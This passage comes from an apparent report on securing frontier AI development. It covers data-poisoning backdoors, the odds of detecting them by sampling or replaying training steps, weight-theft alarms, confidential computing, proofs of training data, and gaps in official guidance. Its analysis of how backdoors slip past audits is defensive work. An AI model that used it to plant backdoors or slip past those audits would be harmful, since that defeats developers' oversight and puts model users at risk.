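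Stricter controls interfere much more with research. RAND's SL3 rules out popular tools for studying a model's internals, and at SL5 researchers would have to work on an isolated network. A company can reasonably hesitate over those measures, but it has much less excuse for leaving an exposed key active.

### Code review when the change is in the data

In code review, a second engineer reads a change before it enters a program. The change is usually short, and the reviewer can work out what it does. Pretraining data is far too large to review this way. A set of 15 trillion tokens contains roughly 11 trillion words. A person reading 250 words a minute for 2,000 hours a year would read 30 million words, so the whole set would take more than 350,000 person-years.

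Random checks hardly help against a small amount of poisoned data. If 250 documents out of 15 billion are poisoned, a sample of one million has less than a 2 per cent chance of containing one. Reviewers might not recognise a poisoned document anyway. *AI Data Security* (2025), joint guidance from the NSA and other security agencies in the United States, Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, accepts that subtle edits can look valid to people. It calls filtering malicious text from web-scale data "a best-effort endeavor".

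Fine-tuning sets are small enough to read. At 20,000 tokens an hour, a reviewer could read the 6,000 examples of insecure code that made GPT-4o misaligned in about 90 hours, assuming 300 tokens each. This is practical for an important model, but the reviewer would have to read the users' requests as well as the code.

For larger sets, the nearest workable substitute is to review how the data changed and who changed it. The agencies recommend these steps:

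1. Record a hash of the original data and sign it.
2. Have each person who revises the data sign the revision.
3. Keep the history in a ledger that allows additions but no deletions.
4. Check the database's certificate when a training run opens it.
5. If the check fails, abort the run and audit the whole database.

An engineer can still review the scripts that collect and filter the data, because these are short, and a summary of changes to the data since the last version, such as new suppliers or a sudden increase in text from one website. With these reviews, as with the tamper-proof record that Forethought proposed, an insider would have to submit poisoned data openly.

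The records will also have gaps. Booth and colleagues recommend tracking the origin of all training data "when known" and documenting what is unknown. For web pages with no trusted original, the agencies suggest accepting a piece of data only if it appears on many websites. An attacker would then have to alter many sites, but the rule would discard much useful text that appears only once.

### Reproducible builds when training does not repeat

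A reproducible build lets an independent engineer compile a program from its source code and get exactly the same file as the publisher. If the files differ, someone may have tampered with the publisher's build system. Repeating a training run usually produces different weights even without tampering, so the same comparison is not a reliable test for tampering with training.

The main reason is rounding. Suppose a computer keeps only three significant digits and has to add 1,000, 4 and 4. If it adds 1,000 and 4 first, it rounds 1,004 down to 1,000, and the second 4 disappears in the same way. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 1,008 and rounds this up to 1,010. A GPU splits long sums among thousands of small processors, and different GPUs combine the parts in different orders. Each training step starts from the weights that the previous step produced, so these tiny differences accumulate.

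*OPEN-1B* (Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes deterministic programs, which give the same result every time on the same machine, from reproducible ones, which give bit-for-bit identical results on different kinds of machine. Outside auditors generally need reproducibility, because few of them own a copy of the developer's computing cluster.

Their company, Gensyn, trained a model with 1.6 billion weights to meet the stricter standard. The software adds numbers in a fixed order on every chip. It calculates each random number from the seed and its position in the sequence, so the result does not depend on how the machines divide the work. The order of the training data also stays the same when the number of machines changes. Gensyn published the data, the code and a checkpoint for every 100 steps, so anyone can replay a step on an ordinary computer and compare the result.

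Replaying the whole run on one machine is infeasible, so Gensyn wants many auditors to check different steps. If they check a random fraction *f* of the steps, and a saboteur used undeclared data in *k* of them, the chance of catching at least one is

1 − (1 − *f*)^*k*.

If a saboteur spread 250 undeclared documents across 250 steps, checking 2 per cent of steps would have a 99.4 per cent chance of catching at least one. If all the documents were in one step, the chance would be only 2 per cent. However, Souly and colleagues found in one experiment that an attack needed more poisoned examples when many shared a batch, so putting them all in one step may make the attack less effective.

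A commercial developer is unlikely to publish its data and checkpoints, but it could let an internal team or a trusted outside auditor replay training steps on its premises. Exact replay is possible at larger scales. *Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core* (2026) reports that the software DeepSeek used to train its V4 model is deterministic from end to end. It also cites an approach in which fixing the order of operations reduced the speed of matrix multiplication, the main calculation in training, by about 20 per cent.

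Estimates of how much reproducibility slows computation vary widely. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) describes work by Thinking Machines Lab, which obtained identical answers from an 8-billion-weight model in 1,000 repeated runs. The first version reduced throughput by about 61.5 per cent, and another team later cut the loss to about 34 per cent. These figures are for answering prompts, so they are a poor guide to how much training would slow down, but they do show how much good engineering can reduce the loss.

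Until exact replay is affordable, a developer can repeat short stretches of a run from a saved checkpoint on similar hardware and allow for small differences. This should expose a large unexplained change, such as a much higher learning rate than recorded, but a small amount of poisoned data might produce a difference within the allowed range. Even if a repeated step matches exactly, confirming that it ran as recorded, the recorded code or data could still be unsafe.

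### Data-loss alarms when researchers move terabytes

Most companies can treat a very large outgoing file as suspicious. But at an AI developer, training jobs save checkpoints of several terabytes, and researchers copy them between clusters as part of ordinary work. Suppose there are 1,000 large transfers a day and an alarm wrongly flags 1 per cent of them. Analysts would investigate ten false alarms a day, and might soon stop taking any alarm seriously.

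File size also would not reveal a theft like Ding's, because the files were small. A single size threshold for the whole company will either stop researchers from working or let such files through.

A better alarm responds to where a file is going and what it contains. The developer can label every file that holds weights, limit copies to approved storage, and investigate any attempt to send a labeled file elsewhere, whatever its size. The developer still needs egress limits at the edge of the protected network in case someone removes the label or disguises the file. Uploads of internal documents to personal accounts should set off the same alarm.

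The developer can also reduce the number of transfers by having staff work with the weights where they are stored. Booth and colleagues recommend allowing only indirect access to weights, as RAND does at SL3, and suggest that developers consider preventing all human access. This would make a copy to an employee's own machine easy to recognise as abnormal, but researchers could no longer use tools that read the weights directly.

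None of these alarms would have prevented the LLaMA or Mistral leaks, since the developers had sent the files out themselves.

### Confidential computing on AI chips

Encryption normally protects a file in storage or in transit across a network. But a computer has to decrypt the file to use it, and the machine's administrator may then be able to copy it. Confidential computing is meant to prevent this. It could let a developer run its model in someone else's data centre, or on a customer's premises, without letting the operator read the weights.

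Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, explain how it works on recent Intel processors and Nvidia GPUs:

1. The processor creates an isolated area of memory and encrypts it with keys that the machine's operator never has.
2. The hardware measures the software loaded into that area and signs the measurement. This is called attestation.
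3. The owner of the weights checks the signature and confirms that the software is the approved version before trusting the machine with the model.
4. The hardware encrypts data as it passes between the processor and the GPUs, and between one GPU and another.

With such a system, Mistral's early-access customer could perhaps have used the model without holding a readable copy.

Confidential computing can run with little slowdown. Asad and Grunseid compared the same machine with it on and off. When they configured the software well, serving a large model was about 1.5 per cent slower on four GPUs and 3 per cent slower on eight. Poor configurations made it 30 to 40 per cent slower. Both researchers work for Confidential.ai, a company in the field with an interest in low figures, but their paired tests are a sound way to measure the difference.

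Training slows down more because GPUs constantly exchange data, which the hardware has to encrypt. In most of the training tests, each step took about 11 to 13 per cent longer, which would add roughly a week to a 60-day run. With a more compact 8-bit number format, the increase was 24 per cent. Nvidia also disables detailed performance tools in this mode to prevent leaks, so engineers would find it harder to speed up their code.

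These tests used a single machine with eight GPUs, whereas frontier training runs on many machines. Confidential mode currently blocks direct transfers between GPUs in different machines, and Asad and Grunseid did not measure the effect. The overhead of confidential mode in frontier training could therefore be much higher than they measured.

They also did not test whether the protection holds against an attacker. Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2025) examined Nvidia's design in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* and found it hard to assess because much of it is secret and complex. The GPU depends on the protected area in the main processor, and researchers have repeatedly found flaws in the Intel and AMD versions. The design does not promise availability, so an operator can still switch the machine off. It also does not claim to stop sophisticated physical attacks on the chip, which matters if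 the attacker is a state that controls the building.

The protection also varies between chip generations. *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025) reports that Nvidia's H100 leaves GPU memory and the links between GPUs unencrypted, while the next generation encrypts both. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) reports that researchers have extracted a root secret from one type of AMD processor. Attestation, a system's evidence of which software it is running, depends on such secrets, so extracting one can make attestation worthless on the affected machine.

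Even perfect hardware would not fully protect against insiders, because attestation identifies the software that is running but does not show that it is safe. If an employee gets a malicious program approved, it will pass attestation. Developers would still need code review and two-party authorisation for software inside the protected area, and a limit on what that software can send out.

### Proving what a model was trained on

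Customers and regulators may want evidence that a developer used the data it declared, and a signed list is only the developer's claim. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) proposed "Proof-of-Training-Data", a procedure that lets a developer convince a verifier of which data produced a set of weights.

Their approach builds on proof-of-learning, an earlier method. As *Reclaiming the Digital Commons* (2023) explains, the developer saves checkpoints during training and records which data it used between them. A verifier reruns parts of the training and rejects the proof if the resulting weights differ too much from the saved ones. The developer has to reveal its checkpoints and data to the verifier, which many companies would resist.

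Choi and colleagues added two checks. First, the developer commits to its random seed before training, so it cannot choose a convenient one afterwards. Second, because models fit recently seen data unusually well for a while, the verifier looks for this effect on the data the developer says it has just used. If a checkpoint doesn't show it, the record may be false. In experiments, these methods caught every attack known from earlier work on proof-of-learning.

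But Donaghy and colleagues warn that both methods could miss a backdoor, because the evidence is statistical and planting one takes very little data. The verifier has to tolerate some variation between runs, and the effect of a few poisoned documents may fall within that variation.

A zero-knowledge proof offers much stronger evidence and keeps the data private. The developer first publishes a commitment, a short fingerprint that fixes the data and weights without revealing them. The developer then writes the training calculation as a very large set of equations and produces a proof that the hidden values satisfy them all. Anyone can check the proof quickly, and a false one has a negligible chance of passing.

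Producing the proof is slow. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) reports that one fine-tuning step takes two to four minutes to prove for models with 3 to 13 billion weights. This is about 1,000 times as long as the step itself, even though the method trains only a small addition to the model. Proving a job of 1,000 steps would take 33 to 67 hours. If the same ratio applied to a 60-day pretraining run, the proof would take about 160 years on the same number of machines.

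The proof takes so much computation partly because it has to account for every intermediate value. One such step for a 7-billion-weight model used about 2.9 terabytes of GPU memory in total, and it fitted on one 80-gigabyte GPU only because the software processed one layer at a time. Better hardware and methods will probably make proofs faster, but even after a 100-fold speedup, a proof would still take ten times as long as training.

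In *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026), the developer commits to the finished weights and proves how well the model scores on text chosen by an auditor, without proving how it was trained. For a model with 13 billion weights, the main calculations take 131 seconds to prove, and the auditor can check the result in under half a second. This could show that a company had not exaggerated a model's ability, but not what data produced it. If the model had a backdoor, an auditor who did not know the trigger would see a normal score.

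Trusted hardware is a faster alternative to cryptographic proofs. The chip can sign a record of the software and data it used, so nobody has to prove each calculation. *PAL*M* (2026) applies this idea to large generative models, but assumes that the processors work as designed and excludes physical attacks. Xia and colleagues note that cryptographic proofs avoid the need to trust the hardware's manufacturer, but are still too slow for large training runs.

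Even the best of these methods shows only that the developer trained on the stated data. Like a signed model's inventory, it cannot show that the data was clean, but it could help trace the affected models if someone later found that the data was poisoned.

### Where official guidance falls short

NIST has not yet published detailed controls for AI developers. It is preparing "overlays", which adapt its general catalogue of security controls to particular kinds of AI system. On 20 October 2026 it renamed the project *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*, following the administration's use of "Super Intelligence" for AI. At that date the project's latest document was still the January outline, although NIST had planned a full public draft by the end of June. It planned to finish the series, including the volume for developers, in 2027.

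The January outline is for organisations that use predictive AI, such as software that forecasts equipment failures, and some of it would suit a frontier developer badly. It assumes that stolen data may do less harm during development and training than after deployment, but a frontier developer's unreleased checkpoints are among its most valuable files. The outline also starts from NIST's set of controls for moderate-impact systems, which seems too low for weights that a foreign state might try to steal.

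Booth and colleagues' profile is closer to developers' needs. It dates from July 2024, and NIST still listed it as the final version in March 2026. NIST is revising the general framework that the profile builds on and released a draft of version 1.2 in December 2025, according to NIST's *Secure Software Development Framework*. The profile does not cover the operation of finished systems, which excludes changes to a live system prompt like the one at xAI. It gives high priority to scanning every model for backdoors but does not specify a method, and the blind audits suggest that no current method could do this reliably.

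Developers should not rely on extra clean data to remove a backdoor, though it may still help against other kinds of poisoning. The joint guidance that NSA and its partners issued in May 2025 recommends adding clean data to outnumber a few poisoned examples so that the model "forgets" them. But five months later, Souly and colleagues found that extra clean data gave little protection against a backdoor, and Clarke and colleagues then found that it can strengthen one.

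The agencies also suggest that a gradual decline in a model's performance probably means the world has changed since training, while an abrupt decline is more likely to come from an attack. This rule may be a useful first guess for a company running a finished model, but it is risky for a developer that suspects an insider. The covert sabotage that worries Thiergart would take effect gradually, so staff who followed the rule would probably mistake it for ordinary drift.
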